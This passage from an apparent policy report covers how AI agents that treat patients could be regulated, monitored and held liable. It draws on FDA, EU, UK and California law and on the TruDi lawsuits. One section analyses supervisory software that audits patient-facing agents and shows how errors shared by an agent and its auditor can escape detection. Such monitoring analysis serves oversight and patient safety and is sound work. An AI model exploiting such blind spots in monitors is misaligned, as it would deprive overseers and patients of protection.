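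The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, also objects to testing for general "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. The MedAgentBench results support this preference, because a model that did well on the questions didn't always do well on the actions.

Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, told STAT that the agency aims to issue formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington's lawyers think this could take months or years. Sources disagree about whether any generative device is already on the American market. MedTech Dive reported that no device uses generative AI in a regulated way, whereas Innolitics counts UpDoc's insulin software as one, in which fixed rules set the dose.

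Other parts of the government want to move faster. In November the agency that runs Medicare published a non-binding roadmap, which National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* summarises. The agency supports the competency approach and a national standard in place of differing state rules, which could affect schemes such as Utah's. It also proposes that clinical AI should be "better than today". It cites, as evidence of AI's promise, a study in which a Microsoft tool correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. But the doctors worked without reference books or colleagues, and no patient received treatment, so the result is weak evidence of whether an agent could look after someone overnight.

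According to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026), the roadmap favours starting with lower-risk uses and allowing more autonomy if the evidence supports it. It also proposes paying for results, such as better control of a chronic illness. Whether hospitals adopt an agent could depend on payment, as it did for SEDASYS.

Some products may reach patients without the usual authorisation. Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA unveil a digital health pilot for chronic conditions* describes TEMPO, a pilot in which the FDA can choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, for selected digital devices. The FDA expected to choose up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a draft bill that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill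 Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

If every software update needed a new application, patients could wait months for improvements that the manufacturer already knew how to make. American law therefore lets a manufacturer agree certain changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, the tests that each new version must pass, and the risks the changes could create. According to Covington, the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

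A plan for the heart-failure agent might let the company retrain the part that turns a patient's answers into data. Each new version would have to find at least 98% of the reports of breathlessness in recorded calls that the developers had set aside, and do no worse for patients with strong accents. A version that failed would not be released. Raising the maximum furosemide dose from 80 to 120 mg would change the treatment itself, so the company would probably need a new application.

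These plans work less well when a supplier changes the underlying language model. A contract can fix the version and require notice of updates, but Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a supplier may also discontinue a model or cut off access. The device maker then needs another model that has already passed the tests.

Innolitics has suggested repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. Suppose the agent misreads 1% of calls and an update raises this to 2%. A test on 500 different recordings each night would find about five errors before the update and ten after it. If the company investigated whenever it found more than ten errors, it would have a false alarm about every ten weeks. After the update, it would have a 42% chance of noticing the change on the first night and an 80% chance within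 three nights.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, two laws apply to an agent that treats patients. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, requires all but the lowest-risk software to have a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices. The highest risk class includes closed-loop treatment devices and software whose advice could cause death.

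The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. It adds requirements for training data, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity to those of medical device law. The manufacturer can use one assessment to show that it meets both laws. Hospitals also have duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs for at least six months. The Act also allows for changes that the manufacturer described in the original assessment, much as an American change plan does.

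An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, including systems that decide which emergency patients need care first, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices.

The rules may still change before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems would no longer apply to these devices directly, although the Commission could add similar requirements to device law. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal.

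In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under device regulations from 2002, which predate language models. Some software is in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products, and the MHRA has said it wants stricter classification. Since June 2025, stronger rules have applied to the monitoring of devices after sale. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test products under its supervision to find problems with the current rules. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in health care during 2026.

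### Proposals to license AI as a practitioner

Some researchers would go further than the FDA and license AI systems roughly as states license doctors. Innolitics reports that the FDA cites a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, published in *JAMA* in 2026. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would combine the two approaches by letting AI prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the product.

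| | Device authorisation | A doctor's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | A product for a stated use | A person's work across a profession |
| Rests on | Evidence about that product | Exams and years of supervised practice |
| Comes from, in the US | The FDA | A state board |
| After a change | The product may need another review | The licence continues as the doctor learns |
| After serious harm | A recall or restriction | Discipline, suspension or loss of the licence |

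A licence suits an agent with many tasks because device authorisation depends on a stated use, and few companies could list every situation an agent might encounter on a ward. Licensing could also let an agent start under close supervision and earn more independence. The scheme could include regular renewal and a board that hears complaints.

However, an exam is less informative about software than about a doctor. Examiners can assume that a doctor who knows the right potassium dose can also find the right patient and enter the order. The PhysicianBench results show that this assumption fails for agents. An agent may also be running on a different model a month after the exam, so the result may no longer apply to it.

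When a board suspends a doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients, but suspending an agent could leave thousands of people without their usual care on the same night. A licence also wouldn't show that a morphine pump stops when it should, so an agent that controls equipment would still need device authorisation. Supervised stages and regular renewal could be useful additions to that authorisation.

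### From a log entry to withdrawal

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find problems that nobody predicted. The argument is somewhat persuasive for software that changes often.

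The drawback of monitoring is that patients may suffer harm before it reveals a fault. Consider an agent that looks after 2,000 patients, two of whom suffer serious harm in an average month. A faulty update doubles that rate. If the health system investigates after any month with six or more serious harms, the investigation will start four to five months after the update, on average. By then the update will have seriously harmed about nine patients. The delay will be longer if staff fail to recognise some of the harm. Repeating benchmark tests could reveal the fault within days, but only if they include the kind of case that the agent now gets wrong.

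Monitoring starts with a log, which should record for each decision the information the agent received, the version of the model and its instructions, every action and its result, and the name of anyone who approved the decision. If three of the heart-failure agent's patients are admitted to hospital with low potassium, the health system can use the log to find the other patients treated by the same version.

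The health system might notice a problem from these admissions, a complaint, a clinician's review of sample conversations, or a check for drift, meaning a change in patients or data since the original tests. MedTech Dive reported that device makers had opposed universal monitoring requirements before the FDA published its paper. AdvaMed, their trade group, wanted requirements that depended on risk and used existing quality rules. Even under that approach, an agent that changes doses by itself would need close monitoring.

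Investigators would rerun each of the three cases several times, because the agent's answers may vary. They might find that, since an update, the agent has been recording blood tests from "about a month ago" as recent, so old potassium results pass the 14-day rule. The manufacturer also has to inform the regulator. Under EU device law, it normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if the patient has died.

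In the meantime, the health system can restrict the agent. For example, it could block dose increases unless the laboratory's own record confirms the date of the test, while patients keep their daily calls. Withdrawing the agent is safer if nobody can find the cause, or if the fault affects something the agent needs for every patient, such as recognising breathlessness. The health system should decide in advance what would trigger each step, because once a clinic depends on an agent, its managers will have strong reasons to wait for more evidence before acting.

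### Software that supervises the agents

No clinician could read every conversation an agent has with 2,000 patients. Stanford's supervisory software for the ADVOCATE programme is meant to check the patient-facing agents in three stages: an outlier filter, a set of rules and an auditing agent.

Each stage could catch a different mistake. If the heart-failure agent told a patient to take eight furosemide tablets, the filter could flag the dose because few similar patients take so much. The rules could catch an ordinary dose that is wrong for this patient, such as a higher dose when potassium is already low. The auditing agent could flag a plan that contradicts what the patient said on the phone.

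All three checks might still miss the problem with the man who has been sleeping in his armchair. Doubling a diuretic after a 2 kg weight gain isn't unusual, and the facts in his record pass every rule. The auditing agent could help if it had the original call, not just the data the first agent extracted, and recognised why someone with heart failure might sleep in a chair. If both agents use similar language models, they may both miss this sign.

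If the patient-facing agent makes 30 serious errors in a month and the auditor misses 10% of errors at random, three would go undetected. But if ten of the 30 came from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the auditor would miss all ten and about two of the other 20, so about 12 would go undetected. An auditor built on a different model might share fewer errors, but models trained on similar text can still have the same gaps.

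The health system therefore needs checks that don't depend on either agent. A nurse could phone a random sample of patients, and the clinic could compare the agents' decisions with hospital admissions and blood results. The clinic could also plant errors and count how many the supervisory software catches. The FDA has asked whether supervisory agents could do part of the monitoring after a device goes on sale. If the supervisory software can block a treatment, its failures can hurt patients, so it needs a hazard analysis too.

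### Accreditation of hospitals

A regulator can authorise an agent, but it can't check how well every hospital uses it. Accreditors already inspect hospitals and could do some of this checking. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on using AI in health care. It covers governance, privacy, data security, ongoing quality checks, confidential safety reporting, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The two organisations also planned a voluntary certification. URAC, another American accreditor, launched an AI accreditation programme the same month, with separate tracks for developers and for organisations that use AI.

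These schemes mostly assess how an organisation manages AI. A hospital could have a committee, a written policy and complete training records and still have too few nurses to answer an agent's calls. Inspectors would learn more by visiting unannounced at night, timing the response to a test call, and asking staff to show how they would look after patients without the agent.

### When someone switches the system off

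Hospitals have already lost shared software without warning. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. A hospital that plans to borrow staff from neighbouring hospitals when its AI agent fails may find that those hospitals have lost the same agent.

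If a health system switches off an agent that looks after 2,000 people with heart failure, a ten-minute call to each will take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. Few clinics have that many spare nurses, so they need to know whom to call first. If the agent changed a dose in the past week for 5% of the patients, those 100 calls will take about 17 hours, and three nurses could finish them in a day. The clinic could send the other patients a message telling them which doses to take, when to seek help and which number to call.

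The nurses also need a handover they can use. A complete log may run to hundreds of pages for each patient, and it may be on the system that has just failed. One page could list the current drugs and doses, the last change and the reason for it, the end date of any temporary dose, and any tests or replies still outstanding. On a ward, the agent could print this page or save it to a separate computer every few hours. Staff would also need paper charts to record what they give while the agent is off, and someone would have to enter those doses before the agent restarts, because it might otherwise give them again.

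A hospital can test its plan for working without the agent by running drills. The first might switch the agent off for five patients in the daytime, with extra staff present, and a later one might switch it off on an ordinary night. The hospital could time how long nurses take to find each patient's current dose and count how many drugs they give late. The drills should include staff who joined after the hospital began using the agent, because they may never have done the work without it.

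If a hospital has cut its night shift because the agent does much of the work, it may have nobody to take over if the agent is switched off. It might then keep a faulty agent running because doing otherwise would be more dangerous. Before cutting any posts, the hospital should work out how many people it would need on the first night without the agent, and count their pay as part of the agent's cost.

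## Accountability when a patient is harmed

Suppose the overnight morphine agent counts the husband's breaths instead of his wife's and keeps the pump running after her breathing has slowed. She dies before morning. Her husband will want to know what happened, and he may have a right to compensation. Someone may deserve discipline or prosecution. The hospice also has to prevent the same error from killing another patient at home.

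Compensating the family, explaining what happened, preventing a repeat and holding people to account can get in each other's way, though people often expect one process to do all four. A company can pay a family on condition that nobody discusses the case, so the family gets money but no explanation. A nurse who fears for her licence may say as little as possible, and investigators may then never learn how to prevent a repeat. If a faulty sensor contributed to the harm, dismissing her wouldn't fix it. At Gosport, the inquiry gave families an explanation, but many of them later learned that nobody would face charges.

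### What a family would have to prove

Most claims for compensation rest on negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, or on product liability. A bill analysis by the California Legislature summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. To show that a nurse's negligence caused a patient's death, the family has to prove that a competent nurse would have acted differently and that this would probably have prevented the death.

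Product liability concerns the product rather than anyone's conduct. It is often strict, meaning the maker can be liable even if it was careful. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the claimant must show a defect, damage, and a causal link between them.

| Claim | Usual defendant | What the family must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A doctor or nurse | Their care fell below a competent standard and caused the death |
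| Employer's responsibility for staff | The hospice or hospital | An employee was negligent while at work |
| The organisation's own negligence | The hospice or hospital | It chose, staffed or monitored the system carelessly, and this caused the death |
| Product liability | The maker | The product was defective, and the defect caused the death |

Software makes each of these harder to prove. The maker usually holds the logs and test results, and by the time anyone asks for the version that failed, the maker may have replaced it. An agent built on a language model may also give different answers when experts rerun it on the same night's data. If it misses the slow breathing in 3 of 100 reruns, the two sides can argue over whether that is a defect or an error rate any monitor would have.

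If a morphine overdose kills a patient who was already dying of pancreatic cancer, her death certificate may list only the cancer, and nobody may think to test her blood for morphine. Compensation for her lost years of life would also be small, so a lawyer paid only out of that compensation might turn the case down.

### The lawsuits over TruDi

A dispute in Texas over TruDi, a surgical navigation system, shows how hard it can be even to choose whom to sue. TruDi shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software. According to the February 2026 Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change, one of them about an injury, and at least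 100 after it. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people, including two who had strokes after damage to a major artery.

These counts don't show that AI caused the injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one event. The reports also don't include the number of operations surgeons performed with TruDi. If that number rose about twelvefold after the change, the rate of reports stayed the same. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI.

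Both stroke patients have sued. One of them, Erin Ralph, had her operation in June 2022. She wanted to find out whether her injury was the fault of the surgeon, the company that monitored her nerves during the operation, or the device. She had already obtained a statement from the surgeon and questioned the monitoring company, but had not received a clear answer. A trial court then ordered Acclarent to answer questions and hand over documents before she sued.

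An appeals court reversed the order on 7 June 2024, two weeks before Ralph's time to sue Acclarent ran out. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, wrote that Ralph had repeated the wording of the procedural rule without explaining why she needed the evidence before suing. He also noted that she already had some evidence of a defect, and that Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the supplier of the AI. Yeary (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend device makers, welcomed the ruling. She argued that early disclosure puts all the burden on the company, and that claimants should commit to a lawsuit before they see its files. Requiring this protects companies from speculative searches of their files, but an injured patient may have to pay for an expensive lawsuit to find out whether she has a valid claim.

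Ralph did sue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) cites a court filing from January 2025 in which she was still trying to compel evidence from the surgeon, who was not a defendant.

The second patient, Donna Fernihough, alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology and went ahead despite the surgeon's warning. Reuters couldn't establish whether he gave that warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material secret. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases alone can't separate the effect of the device from the effect of how he used it. He had also received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent, which either side could use to challenge his evidence. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Both cases were still open when Reuters published.

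### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, establishes that software is a product. It covers products that companies first sell or put into use on or after 9 December 2026. The original text left out 9 December itself, and a correction in May 2026 added it. Products first sold or put into use before that date stay under the 1985 directive. If an agent goes on sale in November 2026 and gets a new language model the following March, it could be unclear whether the change is big enough to bring it under the new rules.

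A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, any ability it has to keep learning, and whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a breathing monitor, failed to do so.

Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

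- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The maker can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

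The directive wouldn't have given Ralph the company's files before she sued, because its right to evidence applies to people already claiming in court, but it might have helped her afterwards. The directive might also have weakened the argument that Acclarent only distributed the device, since a company that presents itself as the maker by putting its name on a product counts as its manufacturer.

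Makers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states may remove this defence. Makers can't avoid liability on the grounds that the defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update under their control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The injured person usually has three years to bring a claim, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible.

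A directive takes effect through national law, and not every country was ready. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported five days before the deadline that Ireland hadn't published a draft law. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage.

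### The missing European law on negligence

The product directive doesn't make it easier to prove that a hospital used an agent carelessly. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have done so. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree.

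The argument has since restarted. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. A week later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members were split over bringing the rules back.

*Italy's Evolving AI Framework* (Mondaq) describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation, and the right to claim directly from the liability insurer. The decree also makes it a crime to leave out mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system when this endangers life. How far that crime applies to medical devices may depend on the AI Act, whose high-risk duties don't apply to them until August 2028.

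In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products under strict liability. Its final report is due in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to change the law.

### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316 applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was at fault.

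California's law stops a maker from treating its AI agent as if it were a separate wrongdoer. It gives patients no new right to compensation or evidence, and a family still has to prove negligence or a defect. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which is closer to the text than the "simple but powerful guardrail" described in Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

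### One death under both laws

Suppose the agent's log shows 15 breaths a minute, all of them the husband's, for 40 minutes after the woman had stopped breathing.

Under the directive, the log would make a claim against the maker plausible, and what it shows might count as an obvious malfunction. Once the husband had established the defect, the court would presume that it caused the death, because a missed overdose typically kills by stopping the patient's breathing. The maker could answer that the cancer killed her, and the level of morphine in her blood would then be the most important evidence. The maker might also point to an instruction that nobody else should lie on the sensor, but it is easy to foresee that a husband would lie down beside his dying wife. If the sensor or another component was defective, its manufacturer could also be liable.

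The maker would have to pay the husband in full, even though the hospice had also made mistakes, and then try to recover a share from the hospice under national law. In California, by contrast, each defendant usually pays only its own share of the compensation for the loss of the patient's love and companionship, so the maker would have good reason to blame the hospice, as AB 316 allows.

Federal law could also block the Californian claim. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, bars most state-law claims over a device's design or warnings unless the maker broke the FDA's requirements. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment* (2026) reports a recent example from Texas, where the judge gave the family 28 days to rewrite its claim. An agent that controls an opioid pump might well need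 premarket approval, which could leave the husband with a weaker claim against the maker than a less strict review would.

In both places the husband would have to show that the hospice was negligent. He might argue that it never asked who slept in the bed, ignored an earlier fault report, or had too few nurses that night. The hospice would reply that it used an authorised product as instructed. Courts normally judge care by what competent providers do, but when hardly any hospices use such agents, there is no common practice to compare with. In Italy the new decree could help the husband with evidence and causation, but elsewhere in the EU he would depend on ordinary national law.

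The prescribing doctor set the dose limits. If she hadn't checked the patient's kidney function for months, and failing kidneys had let the morphine build up, she could be liable whatever the sensor did. If her limits were sensible, the claim against her is weak. But in the United States, makers of prescription products normally have a duty to warn the doctor rather than the patient, so a warning in the manual about shared beds could shift some of the blame from the maker to her.

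The agent never called the on-call nurse, so a competent nurse in her place would probably have done nothing different. Her position would be worse if the log showed a low-priority message at 2.10 a.m. that she hadn't opened. Whether that was careless would depend on how many such messages she received and what else she was doing. Under AB 316 she arguably "used" the AI, in which case she couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent acted alone. She could still say that nothing on her screen gave her a reason to act.

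Each side would need different records.

| Side | Records |
|---|---|
| The family | The pump and syringe, a post-mortem or blood test, the agent's full log, earlier reports of the same fault |
| The maker | The exact software version, tests with two people in the bed, the warnings it gave, its response to earlier complaints |
| The hospice | Checks made when it installed the system, that night's rota and call times, training records, fault reports it sent to the maker |
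| The prescriber | Kidney tests, the reasons for the dose limits, what the maker had told her about the sensor |
| The nurse | What her screen showed and when, her other calls, whether she was able to stop the pump |

Some of this evidence can disappear within days if someone cleans the pump and sends it to another patient, or if the maker updates the software remotely. The hospice should lock away the pump and syringe and ask the maker in writing to keep the software version and its logs. The directive's penalty for withholding evidence covers only evidence that the defendant has, so it may not help if the logs never existed. A hospice should therefore check what an agent records before buying it.

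### Why clinicians may absorb the blame

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. She called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

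In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted by her phone, and they criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had done something wrong, but so had the people who gave one person the tedious job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself.

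In 2024, Lawton and colleagues applied a similar argument to medicine, warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who carry the legal responsibility for AI recommendations they can't properly check. A doctor with a queue of renewals to approve and no way of seeing that a blood test is missing would be in a position like that of the nurse in Utah. Automation bias makes this worse, because clinicians have to catch errors that experiments show people often miss.

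There is little evidence so far on how courts treat clinicians who relied on medical AI. An employer or insurer usually pays the compensation, but the clinician must face a disciplinary hearing or a suspended licence personally. Fear of these could also stop staff from reporting near misses, and a third of the nurses in the Black Book poll were already less willing to report them.

Freeing clinicians of all responsibility would also be a mistake, because a nurse who ignores a clear alarm has failed the patient whether a person or a machine raised it. A fairer rule would blame clinicians only for what they could control. If the nurse could not see the problem, did not have time to act or could not stop the pump, responsibility should pass to whoever designed or staffed the arrangement.

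### Strict liability and the safer machine

If the manufacturer is strictly liable, the company that can redesign the sensor pays for the harm, and the family doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The best objection is that strict liability can penalise a manufacturer whose machine is safer than the care it replaces.

Suppose that, among 10,000 patients, ordinary care leads to ten fatal overdoses a year, and families can prove negligence in two. An agent reduces the deaths to five, but families can trace all five to a defect in the agent. Deaths have halved, while payouts have risen from two to five. The maker might then raise its price or exclude the frailest patients, who may need the agent most. Defenders of strict liability can reply that the maker should have a reason to prevent the remaining five deaths, and that the overall fall in deaths does not lessen those five families'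 loss.

### Paying without finding fault

A no-fault scheme pays injured patients regardless of who was to blame. New Zealand's public accident scheme covers treatment injuries on this basis, and in return patients mostly give up the right to sue for compensation. According to Legal 500's account of class actions, state health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France pay claims and then try to recover the money from manufacturers. The EU directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money.

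A levy on each night of care could fund such a scheme. The hazard analysis used an invented rate of one death or serious injury per 40,000 patient-nights. At that rate, a levy of €5 per patient-night would raise €200,000 for each case.

The main objection to a shared fund is that it weakens makers' reason to be careful, because good makers pay for bad ones. Charging makers according to their record, or recovering money from those at fault as the Danish body does, would reduce this problem. Neither would help the husband show that morphine killed his wife, because a no-fault scheme still has to determine whether the treatment or the cancer caused the death.

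### Compulsory insurance

A small company could go bankrupt after one large claim, so a state could require insurance before an agent treats anyone. Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, says it carries malpractice insurance that covers its AI. A patient would need to know how much the policy pays, what it excludes, and whether it still applies after the AI is updated. An insurer might also demand better tests or fewer patients per nurse, and charge more to companies that refuse.

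Insurance works best when losses are independent, as most car crashes are, but one faulty update to an AI agent could harm patients in thousands of homes on the same night. If 50 families each had a valid claim for $1 million and the policy paid at most $10 million in total, each family would get $200,000 from it. Insurers also have almost no claims history to base prices on, so they may charge too little and fail, or exclude the errors that patients most need cover for.

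### Investigation on the aviation model

Under international rules, air accident investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law keeps the official investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that people can speak more freely. In England's health service, HSSIB similarly doesn't decide who is liable, and the law protects much of what staff tell it.

When an AI agent is involved, investigators would also need the power to obtain logs from the agent's maker and the supplier of its language model, and to rerun the version that failed.

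The strongest objection comes from families, because the secrecy that encourages a nurse to talk can also keep evidence from the husband. Investigators could keep the interviews confidential but release the machine's records, such as sensor readings, doses and software versions. Scale is a harder problem, because fatal airline crashes are rare and obvious, whereas hospitals harm patients every day and often don't notice. An investigator would have to choose a few cases, and could easily overlook the unexpected death of someone who was already dying. But an investigator who did choose this death could warn every hospice about shared beds within days, while the husband's lawsuit might take years.
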